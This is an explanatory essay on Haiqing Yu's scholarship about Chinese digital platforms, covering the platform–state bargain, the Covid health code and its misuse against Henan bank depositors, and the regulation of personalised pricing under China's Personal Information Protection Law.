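# Haiqing Yu on Chinese digital platforms and algorithmic governance

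## Haiqing Yu's work and her account of the bargain between platforms and the state

Haiqing Yu is a professor of media and communication at RMIT University in Melbourne. She studies Chinese digital platforms, the large online services that people in China use to talk, shop, pay and deal with government, and their effects on social and political life in China, Australia and the wider Asia-Pacific. Her work mainly concerns Tencent, which owns the messaging app WeChat, and Alibaba, whose financial affiliate runs the payment app Alipay. In December 2022 Yu became a Chief Investigator at an Australian research centre, the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), and joined its programs on people and data (Dela Cruz, *Prof Haiqing Yu appointed to Chief Investigator at ADM+S*, 2022). She also held a fellowship from August 2021 to August 2025 to study how individuals,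 families and communities live with social credit, a collection of Chinese schemes that record trustworthiness and give rewards or punishments based on it. The grant was worth A$1,025,000, according to the Australian Research Council's record, *The Social Credit System and Everyday Life in China* (2020).

Her method is close to ethnography. In Digital Asia Hub's *Interview with Haiqing Yu*, from January 2023, she described using the platforms herself, trying out their functions, joining groups and being open about who she is. She does not write about a platform until she has used it for a long time or knows it from the inside. This gives her a good view of what an app is like to use, but she sees much less of what goes on between a company and a ministry. She also said that Chinese interviewees had grown more suspicious of strangers since the pandemic, and that she was concerned about the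 validity and quality of her data.

### Some terms

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of data and software to make, or help make, decisions about people. Yu uses the term broadly. In their introduction to a volume on the subject, *Automating Governance and Data-Driven Scoring in China*, Yu and Creemers cite a scale by Ulrik Roehl that runs from no automation, through semi-automation, to full automation. Roehl divides semi-automation into three levels, in which software collects and presents data, suggests the next step in a procedure, or supports the decision itself. Full automation has two levels, automated decisions and autonomous decisions.

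This broad definition of ADM covers both an algorithm that sets a different price for each shopper and a clerk who types records into a database. Many Chinese systems combine automated and manual work. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a policing database that Yu and Creemers describe, combines personal data harvested automatically from public and private platforms with notes that neighbourhood workers enter by hand. Readers may take "automated" to mean that a machine does the work, even where office staff do most of it. But a narrower definition would leave out much of what Yu wants to examine.

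A super-app is a phone app through which a user can chat, pay, shop and reach public services. The standard examples are WeChat, called Weixin inside China, and Alipay. Much of what a super-app offers comes through mini apps (Tencent calls them mini programs), which run inside the larger app and need no separate installation.

### What each side gives

In *Beyond E-Commerce*, an editorial for the journal *China Perspectives*, Yu (2017) called the relationship between digital platforms and the national government "symbiotic" and placed it at the centre of China's digital economy. She wrote at a time of great official enthusiasm, and cited a *China Daily* figure that put the digital economy at 30.61 per cent of GDP in 2016. That figure is now dated, and a share so large depends on a broad definition of the sector. Yu's own description ranged from Huawei's hardware to blockbuster films.

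The state's contribution begins with industrial policy. Earlier five-year plans had paid for networks and hardware, mostly through state-funded institutions. In 2015 Premier Li Keqiang's annual government report included "Internet Plus", a programme to combine mobile internet, cloud computing and big data with manufacturing, commerce and banking. The plan for 2016 to 2020 then called for "collaborative innovation", with Baidu (the search company), Alibaba and Tencent working closely with government. Yu and Creemers note that these three firms became contractors and operators for online government services, from city services to the pandemic health code. The firms also had room to grow, and Keane and Yu (2019), in *A Digital Empire in the Making*, cite an estimate that they absorbed 75 per cent of successful Chinese start-ups.

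Yu draws on the anthropologist Donald Nonini's point that China's commitment to private property, free markets and free trade is limited and reversible. The state supports entrepreneurs as long as they support the national programme and the Party's leadership. Yu therefore doubts that a naturally enterprising people built the e-commerce boom. In her view, the government set the direction, much as it had in the 1990s, when officials endorsed microcredit to help the tens of millions of people laid off from state enterprises start businesses.

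In return, the companies provide services, including ones that help officials meet their own targets. In 2017, Alibaba and its peers were promoting online selling as a way out of rural poverty, which the Party had promised to end by 2020. Drawing on work by Johan Lagerkvist, Yu also describes an alliance in which private firms help to maintain what officials call a "healthy" and "civilised" internet, meaning a sanitised one. The firms continue to make money, and the government has less need of open coercion. The companies also provide data. The 2017 editorial credited Alibaba's Sesame Credit score with "unprecedented" surveillance of Chinese society, which was more than its evidence supported. Yu's later work with Creemers is more measured and treats social credit as mainly a financial and compliance tool.

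Yu and Creemers, following the legal scholar Julie Cohen, describe a culture of "access-for-data", in which users give platforms information about themselves in return for access. People click through the terms of service, and after a while handing over data feels like an ordinary part of getting anything done. This exchange is not specific to China, and Yu and Creemers do not claim it is. China differs in how much depends on that click and in how close the state is to the company that holds the data. The state benefits from this arrangement, but since 2020 its regulators have also restricted what platforms may do with personal information.

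Yu's most distinctive argument in the editorial is that platforms depend on people whom this three-way exchange leaves out. She calls them an "invisible human infrastructure", a phrase she takes from Elisa Oreglia's research on rural China, and they include small online sellers, resellers and programmers whose work keeps the visible system running. The articles she introduces give examples. Ping Sun studied *manong*, or "code farmers", programmers at small firms in Shenzhen who are the children of migrant factory workers. They had chosen programming, but had also been pushed into it because few other jobs would let them stay in the city. Nicholas Loubere, who studied online lending, argued that bringing poor people into digital finance can expose them to predatory lenders and surveillance, while shifting responsibility for their poverty from the state to themselves.

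Yu contrasts these findings with figures from Alibaba's research arm, which had counted 160,000 online shops run by people with disabilities, with combined yearly sales of 12.4 billion yuan. She does not dispute the numbers, but she objects to the assumption that inclusion in the digital economy is good whatever the terms. Average sales were about 77,500 yuan per shop a year before costs, which gives little indication of whether the sellers were making a living. The editorial does not settle that question. It is a review essay supported by some interviews and observation in five Chinese cities in November 2017, and its claims about labour rely largely on the studies it introduces.

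### Two wallets that do not connect

Most people encounter this arrangement daily through payments. Alipay began as a way to pay on Alibaba's shopping sites. WeChat Pay grew out of a messaging app and took off with digital "red envelopes", small gifts of cash sent to friends and family. Together they have made cash so rare in Chinese cities that the government has had to prosecute businesses for refusing it. Mobile payments totaled 277.4 trillion yuan in 2018 and about 500 trillion in 2022.

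Money cannot pass directly between Alipay and WeChat. Perry, Greiffenhagen and Li (2026), in *Disconnected Platforms, Networked Lives*, explain how people cope. A user who wants to spend 500 yuan from Alipay through WeChat must first withdraw it to a bank account, paying a fee of 0.1 per cent (half a yuan), and then spend it through WeChat from the bank. The fee is trivial, but together with the inconvenience it is enough to keep most money where it is. The people they interviewed treated the two balances almost as different currencies. They chose which app to use with later payments in mind, since those might require a particular app, and turned to friends and family where the two systems did not connect.

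Perry and colleagues attribute the separation to commercial pressure in the absence of any regulatory demand to connect, which makes it an example of the room to grow that the state allowed. Their study also adds to Yu's point about hidden labour. Her 2017 list of unseen workers did not include customers, who on this evidence do a fair amount of unpaid work to make two closed systems work as one. However, the study gives a limited picture of China because it rests on interviews with 22 people between October 2018 and March 2019, most of them educated, urban people in Shenzhen with money to spare. Perry and colleagues deliberately left out migrant workers and the rural poor, the groups Yu worries about most.

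### Super-apps in 2026

WeChat is still growing slowly. Weixin and WeChat together had 1.449 billion monthly accounts, up 2 per cent in a year, according to Tencent's third-quarter results, published on 18 November 2026 (腾讯控股, *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布*, 2026). The larger change is an AI assistant inside the app called Xiaowei. In June, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* that Tencent had started testing it, by voice and text, and planned a full public release in the third quarter. Xiaowei was still in testing when that quarter ended, but in November Tencent's head of public relations, Zhang Jun, said it had 30 million daily users, the first figure the company had released, according to the Phoenix news site (凤凰网, *腾讯张军谈Q3财报*, 2026).

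Tencent is tying Xiaowei closely to mini apps and to shops inside WeChat, so that a request can end in a purchase. The technology site TMTPost (钛媒体) reported in October, in *小微灰度的第130天*, that WeChat's AI will neither recommend nor call up a mini app whose owner has not connected it. If users come to ask the assistant instead of searching for services themselves, an unconnected business may become hard to find, and Tencent sets the terms of connection. Yet Tencent has also given up some control. Chang (2026), in *WeChat to take commands from AI assistants in major shift for Tencent*, described a feature that lets assistants from phone makers such as Huawei and Xiaomi give WeChat instructions, which Tencent had long been reluctant to allow.

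### The bargain abroad

Chinese platforms have also expanded overseas, with the government's encouragement. In 1999 the government announced a "going out" strategy to push Chinese firms into foreign markets. Keane and Yu used Alibaba's record in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan to examine how far the company was following government policy. The dates suggest that Alibaba was often ahead of the government. It opened its Hong Kong office in 2000, several years before officials urged media and cultural firms to go abroad. Its co-founder Jack Ma had his own slogan for the move, "striking out", which evokes martial arts films.

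Alibaba's expansion went differently in Hong Kong, Singapore and Taiwan. In Hong Kong, Alipay launched a local-currency wallet in May 2017 and had a six-figure number of users within two weeks. It competed directly with WeChat Pay and the local Octopus card. Alibaba used Singapore as its regional base and took control of Lazada, a shopping platform active across Southeast Asia. Viewers in Singapore, however, continued to prefer television from South Korea, Hong Kong and Taiwan to programmes from the mainland. Alibaba had more difficulty in Taiwan, where it registered its office through its Singapore company to get round restrictions on mainland investment. In 2015 the authorities accused it of hiding its origins, and after that it kept a low profile. Taiwanese shoppers still bought from its sites, paying through local banks and convenience stores because they could not use Alipay.

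From this Keane and Yu conclude that a Chinese "digital empire" is in the making, built from payment, logistics and shopping networks that serve both the firms' profits and the state's ambitions. The case studies support the claim about profits better than the claim about the state's ambitions. They show a company winning customers, largely on price and convenience, though its association with Beijing was clearly a handicap in Taiwan. They do not establish whether people who buy from Taobao, Alibaba's main shopping site, come to think better of China. Keane and Yu acknowledge that they are speculating about the wider reach of Chinese platforms, warn that Chinese ancestry does not incline people to buy Chinese content, and call for more empirical research.

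Yu has written about WeChat in Australia mostly from its users' point of view. In an opinion piece, she argued that banning it would cut a "lifeline" to China, further alienate a community already facing hostility, and take a choice away from users with no Chinese background. When the press reported that someone had hijacked Prime Minister Scott Morrison's WeChat account, she objected that a complicated story had become a simple anti-China one. These arguments do not settle how great a security risk the app poses. Her co-written 2020 book on China's digital presence in the Asia-Pacific also covered Australian users. In a review titled *China’s Digital Presence in the Asia-Pacific*, Fernacz (2023) found the book valuable but complained that Yu and her co-authors knew the weaknesses of surveys as a measure of influence and did not show how they had avoided them.

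### Popular corporatism

Stockmann and Luo (2025) offer a rival account in *The Digital Dilemma* that gives ordinary users a larger part. They call the Chinese arrangement "popular corporatism" and compare the central government to the chief executive of a very large corporation. The government sets the goals and can coerce, but it lacks the expertise to build services that people want. Platform companies fill this gap as consultants, who supply technical knowledge, data and reach, and as insiders, who carry out government tasks for payment. Because the state needs these companies, they can sometimes refuse its demands.

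The "popular" part depends on what Stockmann and Luo call the citizens' bottom line, the point at which users post less or leave because an app is censored too heavily or their data is handled too carelessly. Companies can see when large groups of users do this, and they have a commercial reason to resist official demands that would cause it. Tencent and Alibaba, for instance, resisted requests to pool their credit data centrally.

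The evidence is unusually good for this field. It includes face-to-face national surveys from 2008 and 2018, with response rates of 72 and 67.1 per cent, as well as interviews with users and company staff, and procurement notices in which the state named particular firms as the only qualified bidders. In the surveys, people who found online discussion more open and diverse also trusted the central government more, which would give the state its own reason to allow some open discussion. But Stockmann and Luo could not see the user data that platforms analyse or observe talks between officials and executives, so the central mechanism, in which users' preferences strengthen a company's resistance to the state, remains partly an inference.

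The two accounts are more alike than their labels suggest. Both describe a partnership that benefits each side, and Yu and Creemers also complain that studies of Chinese authoritarianism overestimate central coordination. The accounts differ on how independent the companies are and how freely users consent. Yu's 2017 editorial describes private firms as willingly co-opted into an alliance of power and money, and it treats much digital inclusion as involuntary. Stockmann and Luo consider participation voluntary enough to matter, because people know the privacy risks, want the loans and the convenience, and could go elsewhere.

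The argument for a bottom line depends on how easily users can go elsewhere. It is strong for social media, where a user who dislikes one site can post on another. Payment is different because the people Perry and colleagues interviewed all had both Alipay and WeChat Pay, and could hardly have managed without either. Moving money from one to the other therefore sent no signal that the state would need to heed. The bottom line also counts only for large groups that a company wants to keep, as Stockmann and Luo say themselves, which leaves Yu's code farmers and indebted villagers with little leverage. Stockmann and Luo also accept that the state can return to top-down command when circumstances demand it, and give the Covid-19 pandemic as their example.

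## How the health code sorted people through WeChat and Alipay

During the Covid-19 pandemic in China, a green, yellow or red QR code on a person's phone determined where they could go. The health code began as a tool for managing office staff, though the government may have returned to top-down command in those years, as Stockmann and Luo say.

Alibaba had made a health code for its own employees on DingTalk, its workplace messaging and meeting app, to monitor them as they returned from the New Year holiday. On 4 February 2020, twelve days after Wuhan went into lockdown, officials in Yuhang, the Hangzhou district where Alibaba has its headquarters, asked the company for a system to manage lockdowns of housing compounds. In *Living in the era of codes*, Yu (2022) describes the public version as a simplified form of the DingTalk code. Thornton reports in *Grid Meets Web* that engineers devised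 a three-colour app on 5 February and tested it the next day on employees of local technology firms. Tencent based its code on the system that controlled staff access to its Shenzhen headquarters. It launched Shenzhen's code on WeChat on 9 February, and Hangzhou announced its own, on Alipay, on 11 February.

Other accounts give slightly different dates. Cong, in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, writes that the Hangzhou city government made the request on 6 February, and *COVID-19 and Health Code* dates Alipay's launch to 9 February. Some of the confusion may be because the district and the city had separate versions. *Public Voice via Social Media* dates the Yuhang district code to 7 February and the Hangzhou city code to 11 February.

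### What went into a colour

To get a code, a user opened the mini app, entered a name, national ID number and address, and answered questions about symptoms and recent travel. The system combined these answers with data it gathered automatically, which Yu sorts into three kinds: where the person had been, how often and how long they had been in a Covid hotspot, and who their close contacts were. Cong names transport systems, telecoms companies and hospitals among the sources but could not identify all of them.

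Yu writes that all the local codes followed the same logic. Thornton gives more weight to local officials, who could change the rules for assigning colours and add their own data. In Suzhou, Alibaba's cloud engineers changed the algorithm at the city's request so officials could mark 8 million migrant workers as "provisionally safe" and easily withdraw that status later.

A green code allowed free movement. Yellow meant medium risk and seven days of self-isolation, and red meant high risk and 14 days of compulsory quarantine. According to Cong, in 2020 people had to report normal health in the app for seven days running to get from yellow back to green, or 14 days running to get back from red. Thornton adds that they also needed a series of negative PCR tests. From May 2021, a gold rim or badge marked full vaccination. Tao, Zhao and Zeuthen describe in *Red, Yellow, Green* how an out-of-date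 test could severely restrict a person's movements whatever the colour of their code.

No law clearly obliged anyone to have a code, but people needed one to board a bus, enter a shop or sometimes leave their own housing compound. People enforced the colours that the software assigned. *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm* (Liu, 2021) draws on interviews with 38 residents in spring 2020, including a community worker whose supervisor had made her a code inspector. Her housing estate was old and had no proper boundary, so she put up iron fences to create an entrance where she could check people. Residents kept breaking the fences or jumping over them.

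Yu calls the code a contact-tracing system, but Cong disagrees and has the stronger argument. Apple and Google's contact-tracing tools used Bluetooth to alert users who had been near an infected person. The Chinese code put the whole population into risk groups and controlled their movement. A person's code could turn yellow because they had been in a city considered high-risk, even if they had no known contact with the virus.

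### Many codes, then one

Each region built its own code, so travellers had to register again when they entered another region, and people complained of "one person, multiple codes". Others complained that their codes turned red although they had not left home for two weeks. The central government launched a national code on 29 February 2020 and later ordered regions to recognise one another's codes and share data by 12 February 2021.

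At the end of March 2020, the national platform's WeChat mini app still gave access to only seven provincial codes. Thornton quotes Qi Tongjun, a data official in Hangzhou, who thought that talk of incompatible technology hid departments' reluctance to give up data that gave them power. Yu's interviewees said they had heard less about the problem since mid-2021. Even then, people preferred the local codes, which had become portals for testing, vaccination and welfare services.

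Yu opens her article with a story that circulated in her WeChat groups in August 2021. A plane from Xining could not land in Lhasa because of bad weather, and air traffic controllers sent it to Chengdu, then a high-risk area. The passengers protested because a stop in Chengdu would turn their codes yellow or red and keep them out of Tibet for one or two weeks. The captain suggested they leave their phones off so the system would have no record of them there, and they agreed. The plane left after half an hour, and everybody's code was still green in Lhasa.

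Yu does not confirm that the flight took place, so the story is better evidence of people's belief that the code followed phones. Yu presents it as a snapshot of the code's "tyranny", but it also shows a weakness in the code as a health measure. The system would have missed anyone who caught the virus in Chengdu, and it would have needlessly confined passengers who all stayed safely in their seats with their phones on. Liu found that people bypassed and gamed the code, so the captain's trick is at least plausible.

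### How Yu studied the code

Yu read central and provincial government policy documents and examined the apps using the walkthrough method. In this method, a researcher goes through an app systematically and notes its functions, rules, intended purpose and the cultural meanings in its design. She and two assistants in China used their own accounts, and she collected ten more codes from people in her WeChat groups, for twelve in all. The assistants also conducted 25 interviews, ten in Wuhan in 2021 and fifteen in Chengdu in early 2022. Yu regularly browsed social media for two years and estimates that she read tens of thousands of posts.

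This material is good for describing what the code looked like and what it was like to live with, but weaker for judging how common any experience was. The ten extra codes came from the groups of a professor's childhood friends, fellow alumni and colleagues. The interviews came from another project, on older people's digital lives and the relatives who help them, and Yu selected the comments about the code. She did not analyse the posts one by one or sample them systematically. A walkthrough shows only what appears on the screen, so it could not show why a particular person's code turned yellow.

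Yu looked at people whom other researchers had left out. Cong left people without smartphones for future research, and nobody in Liu's sample was over 55.

### Older people and the code

Yu writes that by the end of 2020 the health code was on the phones of 986 million people, more than 70 per cent of the population. She cites a report by the China Internet Network Information Center, which publishes China's internet statistics, but the figure appears to be the report's count of people who go online by mobile phone. According to Xinhua's *我国网民规模达9.89亿 学生网民最多* (2021), the report said that nearly 900 million people had applied for a health code and had used it more than 40 billion times. China Daily also gave 900 million, which is about 64 per cent of 1.4 billion people. The lower figure strengthens Yu's argument about exclusion, because it leaves roughly 500 million people without a code,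 some of them children, rather than a little over 400 million.

Older people lose access to everyday activities because they cannot use the technology those activities now require, a problem Yu calls the grey digital divide. In one case that spread online, an elderly woman at a bank could not renew her health insurance because she had no smartphone to show a code or make a payment. In another, a driver made an old man get off a rural bus although he had paid his fare. Yu borrows a Chinese scholar's phrase, "remainder life", to describe people whom a digital system cannot count.

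CNNIC asked people who did not use the internet what difficulties this caused them. The most common answer, from 27.2 per cent, was that they could not get in or out of public places without a health code. Another 25.8 per cent said they could not pay in cash, 24.9 per cent had trouble buying tickets or registering for services, and 24.6 per cent had trouble because offline service counters had closed or cut back. These figures cover non-users of all ages, not only older people. According to Global Times, CNNIC found in December 2021 that 69.7 per cent of elderly people could show their code unaided. But only 43.2 per cent of people aged 60 and over were online, so the 69.7 per cent must refer to older internet users. If so, about 30 per cent of all older people could show the code by themselves.

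After a public outcry, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued notices in late 2020. Businesses could not refuse cash, and a health code could not be the only way into a building, because authorised staff could check a person's status from an ID card. Hospitals had to keep some appointments by telephone and in person. The technology companies changed the apps too. Yu found three additions in the Sichuan code:

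- A family code let a user hold the codes of up to five relatives.
- An offline code, valid for a week, allowed someone without mobile data to show a saved code for staff to scan.
- A function called "help others get health code" let a user fetch a stranger's code by entering their ID number.

In late 2021, a bus driver refused an old man who could not prove his status, and both men were close to tears. An interviewee in her twenties used the function for looking up another person's health code to fetch the man's on her own phone while the other passengers waited. He held her hand until she got off. Yu tells the story to show how ordinary people brought some warmth to the system. It also shows how far the official remedy had fallen short, because a year after the State Council's notice the man still depended on a stranger. The function also weakened privacy if anyone with an ID number could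 look up its owner's status.

### "System" and "lifeworld"

Yu interprets these changes using two terms from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The "system" is the economy and the state administration, which run on money and power. The "lifeworld" is the shared culture and society in which people reach understandings by talking to one another. A common criticism of the health code is that the system had taken over the lifeworld, so that software controlled where people went and they had no say.

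Officials and companies imposed the code, but Yu thinks the public also influenced it. People complained about what it did to their parents and neighbours, and the officials and companies then changed it. She calls the code "non-negotiable and yet adaptable" because nobody could opt out but public pressure could change how it worked. This resembles what she elsewhere calls collaborative authoritarianism, in which public complaint, media, firms and regulators together shape policy.

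A case that Thornton describes supports Yu's argument. In September 2020 Suzhou tried out a "civilisation code", an extension of its health code app that would score residents on behaviour such as driving and volunteering and give high scorers priority access to public services. People attacked the idea online, and the city ended the trial after three days. But the changes Yu documents mostly made the code easier to carry and show, and did little to change who set the colours.

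### Red codes for bank depositors

Yu's evidence ends in February 2022. Four months later, officials in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, used the code to block protests by bank depositors, a purpose unrelated to the virus. Four rural banks in Henan had stopped withdrawals in April, and depositors were travelling from across China to demand their savings. Chang and Luo (2022) reported in *Protesters in China accuse city officials of abusing its COVID passport app* that people's codes turned red when they scanned in at the city's main railway station. Zhang reported in *China officials who abused health codes to stop bank protests punished* that police removed depositors and sent them home.

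When Chinese reporters asked who was responsible, the provincial health commission pointed to the provincial data office, which said that local offices assigned the codes, according to ChinAI's *The Abuse of Red Health Codes*. On 22 June, Zhengzhou's discipline inspectors reported that officials had turned 1,317 depositors' codes red. Of these depositors, 446 had scanned a venue code in Zhengzhou, while the other 871 were elsewhere and had scanned a Zhengzhou venue code that someone had sent them, according to Global Times' *5 officials in C China's Henan punished for abusing the health code* (2022). This pattern suggests that officials had given the system a list of depositors to match against scans.

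China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* set out each person's part and punishment:

| Person | Position | Part | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng Xianbin | Head of social governance at the city's epidemic command centre | Took the decision | Dismissal from Party and government posts |
| Zhang Linlin | Feng's deputy | Took the decision | Serious Party warning and demotion |
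| Chen Chong | Official for health code management | Carried it out | Serious demerit |
| Zhao Yong | Official for social stability | Carried it out | Demerit |
| Yang Yaohuan | Deputy manager of Zhengzhou Big Data Development | Carried it out | Demerit |

In these job titles, "social governance" is the government's term for managing society under Party leadership with the help of firms, local bodies and the public. Feng was also a senior official of the Party commission that oversees law and order in the city. So the people who ran this part of the epidemic response were already responsible for "stability maintenance" (*weiwen*), the official term for preventing protest, petitioning and unrest.

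After the punishments, nine depositors in different provinces told reporters on 8 July that their codes had turned red again, although they had not left their cities, according to Sixth Tone's *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One of them, in Shandong, called Zhengzhou's service hotline, and her code turned green within minutes. The city's data bureau blamed "technical issues" during an upgrade. The depositors' local codes had changed too, which suggests that the data-sharing Beijing had demanded for travellers' convenience also allowed a red code from Zhengzhou to confine someone in another province.

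Yu and Zeuthen (2023), in *Local Politics in the Age of Automated Decision-Making in China*, conclude that a local effort at stability maintenance became a sign of how an authoritarian Party-state and its elites misuse technology to protect their own power. They call the discipline that followed "performative", a display by the central government at the expense of local culprits, and say it reflects the tension between central and local government. They also find that the online reaction showed both the possibilities and the limits of public pressure.

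The mild penalties and the July episode fit that reading. The central government's role is less clear, because a city body investigated and punished the five. Central media did add pressure, and a *People's Daily* commentary called for harsher punishments after the July episode. The 2023 article is also noticeably darker than Yu's 2022 article. The earlier one centered on a sympathetic passenger and engineers who added helpful functions, whereas the Henan case was mainly about a lack of protection for individual rights.

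### Law, appeal and official discretion

The legal scholar Miao argues in *Rule by Algorithm* that in cases like the health code, algorithms serve the function of law without its safeguards. When a police officer or a court restricts someone's movement, that person can in principle ask for a review and appeal, but a person whose code turned red could not see the data or reasoning behind it. Miao adds that rulers benefit from this because algorithms look neutral, and people who recognise a travel ban as a political act see a red code as scientific.

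There were some rules and some ways to object. Zhengzhou's inspectors found that the five officials had broken Henan's own regulations on the code. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 also applied, but *Regulating China's health code system to prepare for future pandemics* points out that it did not define the minimum data officials could collect. The Sichuan code had a "complaint" function, which Yu lists, but she does not say what happened to the complaints. After officials wrongly changed one Zhengzhou resident's code for three days, the resident filed an administrative petition against the province's health authority. But the depositors' main redress was Party and administrative discipline against officials, which gave the depositors no ruling of their own. The central government later issued "nine prohibitions" against misuse, which *A study of Chinese law on restricting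 personal liberty for public health* describes as policy guidance without the force of statute.

Miao's criticism about appeals largely holds, and Yu's account of adaptation does not answer it. Public anger may eventually change a system, but a person in quarantine needs someone to correct a mistake that day. Miao also argues that algorithms carry out the central authorities' wishes uniformly and remove local discretion. This is less convincing, because local officials in Suzhou and Zhengzhou changed the algorithm or its results to suit themselves.

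Public opinion is harder to judge. Yu relies on surveys from early in the pandemic that found majority support for the code, and Thornton cites a 2020 survey of nearly 6,000 people in which over 90 per cent expressed high confidence in it. Thornton argues that opinion later shifted, after data leaks, tragedies caused by excessive controls, and the protests of November 2022. In March 2023 delegates to China's legislature and its main advisory body proposed that government agencies delete or anonymise the data. Wuxi had just destroyed a first batch of a billion records in front of a notary, but few other places followed.

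These events show that serious opposition had developed, but without a later survey to compare with the early ones, it is unclear how many people had changed their minds. *Emotional Evaluation of Digital Governance Technologies by Social Media Users* (2025) found support for the code in popular discussion on Weibo, a large Chinese social media site. But Weibo is censored, and its posts do not reliably reflect the views of people who were afraid to complain or had no smartphone.

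Yu ends her 2022 article by suggesting that a "human touch" might be what the system needed. *Power in the Loop*, a conference paper from August 2026, complicates that suggestion. It found that people who were confident they posed no risk were less likely to call a quarantine decision reasonable when officials had taken part in it than when a big-data model alone had made it, even after the analysis controlled for their trust in government. Women, ethnic minorities and people with rural household registration were especially likely to prefer fully automated decisions, perhaps because they expected officials to treat them unfairly. Communist Party members were more likely to favour human involvement.

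The woman on the bus and the officials in Zhengzhou both intervened in an automated system, but she helped a man show his code, while the officials decided what colour a code would be. People could welcome help like hers and still distrust official control over the colours. Their preference for automated decisions does not make those decisions more accurate. It also carries a risk, as in Henan, where depositors whose codes turned red at the station could not tell from the screen that an official had chosen the colour.

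## Personalised prices on Chinese platforms and how they came to be regulated

Shoppers in China have complained for years that platforms use their data to charge them more than other people for the same hotel room, meal or taxi ride. Like the Henan depositors, they can see the result on their screens but not how the system reached it. The practice is called *dashuju shashu*, or shashu for short. *Dashuju* means big data, and *shashu* literally means "killing the familiar", or taking advantage of people who trust you. Shashu usually means using customers' data to charge loyal ones more than others.

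### How a platform personalises a price

In *From Algorithmic Capitalism to Collaborative Authoritarianism*, a 2022 talk, Yu lists several kinds of data that platforms use to personalise prices. Purchase records separate frequent users from new ones, and location separates rich areas from poor ones. Platforms may also have data on whether someone has an iPhone or a Huawei and which video apps they use. Yu also includes biometric data from cameras in shops. Software uses this data to estimate the most a person will pay, and the platform then decides what price or discount to show. Yu says that loyal customers and iPhone users often pay more than new customers and Android users on food delivery, taxi and travel apps.

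Platforms can vary what users pay without changing a product's displayed price. Guo Ru, a product manager at a large internet company, told Sixth Tone in *China Targets the Algorithms That Made Loyal Shoppers Pay More* (2026) that platforms mostly recommend products to suit the price they think a user will tolerate. She expected them to rely more on coupons in future, with large ones for new users and small ones for existing users.

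In an example with invented numbers, a platform pays a hotel 380 yuan for a room and lists it to everyone at 500 yuan. Lin and Zhou both look at it on the same evening.

| | Lin | Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| What the platform knows | Books every month, has a new iPhone, rarely compares prices | New account, cheap Android phone, has looked three times without booking |
| Most the platform thinks the person will pay | 500 yuan | 430 yuan |
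| Coupon | 10 yuan | 80 yuan |
| Price paid | 490 yuan | 420 yuan |
| Platform's margin | 110 yuan | 40 yuan |

The platform earns 150 yuan from the two bookings. With a single price and no coupons, it would do best to charge 500 yuan. Only Lin would book at that price, and the platform would earn 120 yuan. At 430 yuan both would book, but the platform would earn only 100 yuan in total.

Lin sees the list price and her own small coupon. To learn that Zhou paid less, she would need to see his screen at the same moment, for the same room, dates and cancellation terms. Even then, the platform could say that his coupon was a welcome offer or that the price had changed between the two searches. Only the platform's records would show whether an estimate of what she was willing to pay had affected her coupon.

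Many users have instead tried to get around personalised pricing by switching phones, clearing their cookies or browsing in private mode. Guo suggests shopping on a cheap Android phone and keeping a phrase such as "the fare is too expensive" on the clipboard, in case an app reads it. Users who call themselves the "momo army" adopt the same pink dinosaur as their profile picture. These habits show how widespread the suspicion is, but they are not evidence that the tricks work. Guo also warns that airlines, rather than platforms, often set airfares.

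### Complaints, pledges and a court case

Yu and a research associate studied how lawmakers came to address this suspicion. They examined publicly available news stories, social media posts, government announcements, legal documents, surveys and academic work from 2018 to 2021. They looked for the people, organisations and events that had prompted discussion, and at how these influenced one another before the law changed. Yu and Xuanzi Xu also wrote a chapter on the regulation of these prices for the collection *Automating Governance in China?* (Yu and Creemers, 2025).

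Shashu, the practice of overcharging regular customers, became a hot topic in early 2018, according to Han, Gao and Deng in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination on Online Platforms and Antitrust Enforcement*. Some observers wanted the authorities to use the Anti-Monopoly Law against it, but that law's rules on abuse apply only to firms that dominate their market, and a company can practise shashu without being dominant. In 2020 the Ministry of Culture and Tourism issued rules against the practice for online travel booking. The overseas edition of *People's Daily* called for heavy penalties in January 2021, and that April ten platforms, including JD.com and Meituan, signed a pledge not to do it.

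The best-known court case also dates from 2021. A customer surnamed Hu, a high-tier member of the travel site Trip.com, had paid nearly 2,900 yuan for a lake-view room at a Hilton hotel, but at checkout her invoice showed a price of just under 1,400 yuan. A court in Zhejiang province ordered Trip.com to refund the difference and pay her nearly 4,800 yuan in total. Sixth Tone reports that people often cite the ruling as the first in China to recognise shashu.

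Unlike Lin, Hu had an invoice from the hotel. It showed that the hotel charged far less than she had paid Trip.com, which was good evidence of a very large mark-up. It was much weaker evidence that Trip.com had set the mark-up by analysing her data, because it didn't show what other customers paid Trip.com for the same room. A stranger with a new account might also have paid 2,900 yuan.

The legal scholars Wen Shiyang and Zhu Haoyu (2025) write that successful consumer claims are extremely rare, and that new forms of shashu have appeared during the November shopping festival, with platforms excluding regular customers from promotions. Claims may rarely succeed because shashu is hard to prove, or because it is less common than people think. Yu's sources do not show which explanation is right, because complaints and news stories record what people believed about prices. Yu is cautious on this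 point, writing that the pricing "supposedly" involves automated decisions.

### The Personal Information Protection Law

China's legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law on 20 August 2021, and it took effect on 1 November. Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) deals with automated decisions in three paragraphs:

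- A company that uses personal information for automated decisions must make them transparent and their results fair. It may not apply "unreasonable differential treatment" to people in prices or other terms of trade.
- A company that uses such decisions to target marketing must also offer an option that ignores personal characteristics, or an easy way to refuse.
- When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, that person may ask for an explanation and may refuse a decision made by automated means alone.

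Article 73 of the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, as translated by Creemers and Webster (2021), defines automated decision-making as the use of computer programs to automatically analyse or assess a person's behaviour, habits, interests, or financial, health or credit status, and to make decisions. Wang (2026), in *China*, a survey of the law on automated decisions by public bodies, writes that the law leaves the term undefined, which is true only of Article 24. Wang is right that no national law defines automated *administrative* decisions.

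The legal definition is narrower than Yu's use of the term. It requires a program to have assessed a person, so it excludes a clerk typing records into a database and would also exclude a taxi fare that rises for everybody when it rains. It covers Lin's coupon if the platform calculated it from her booking habits.

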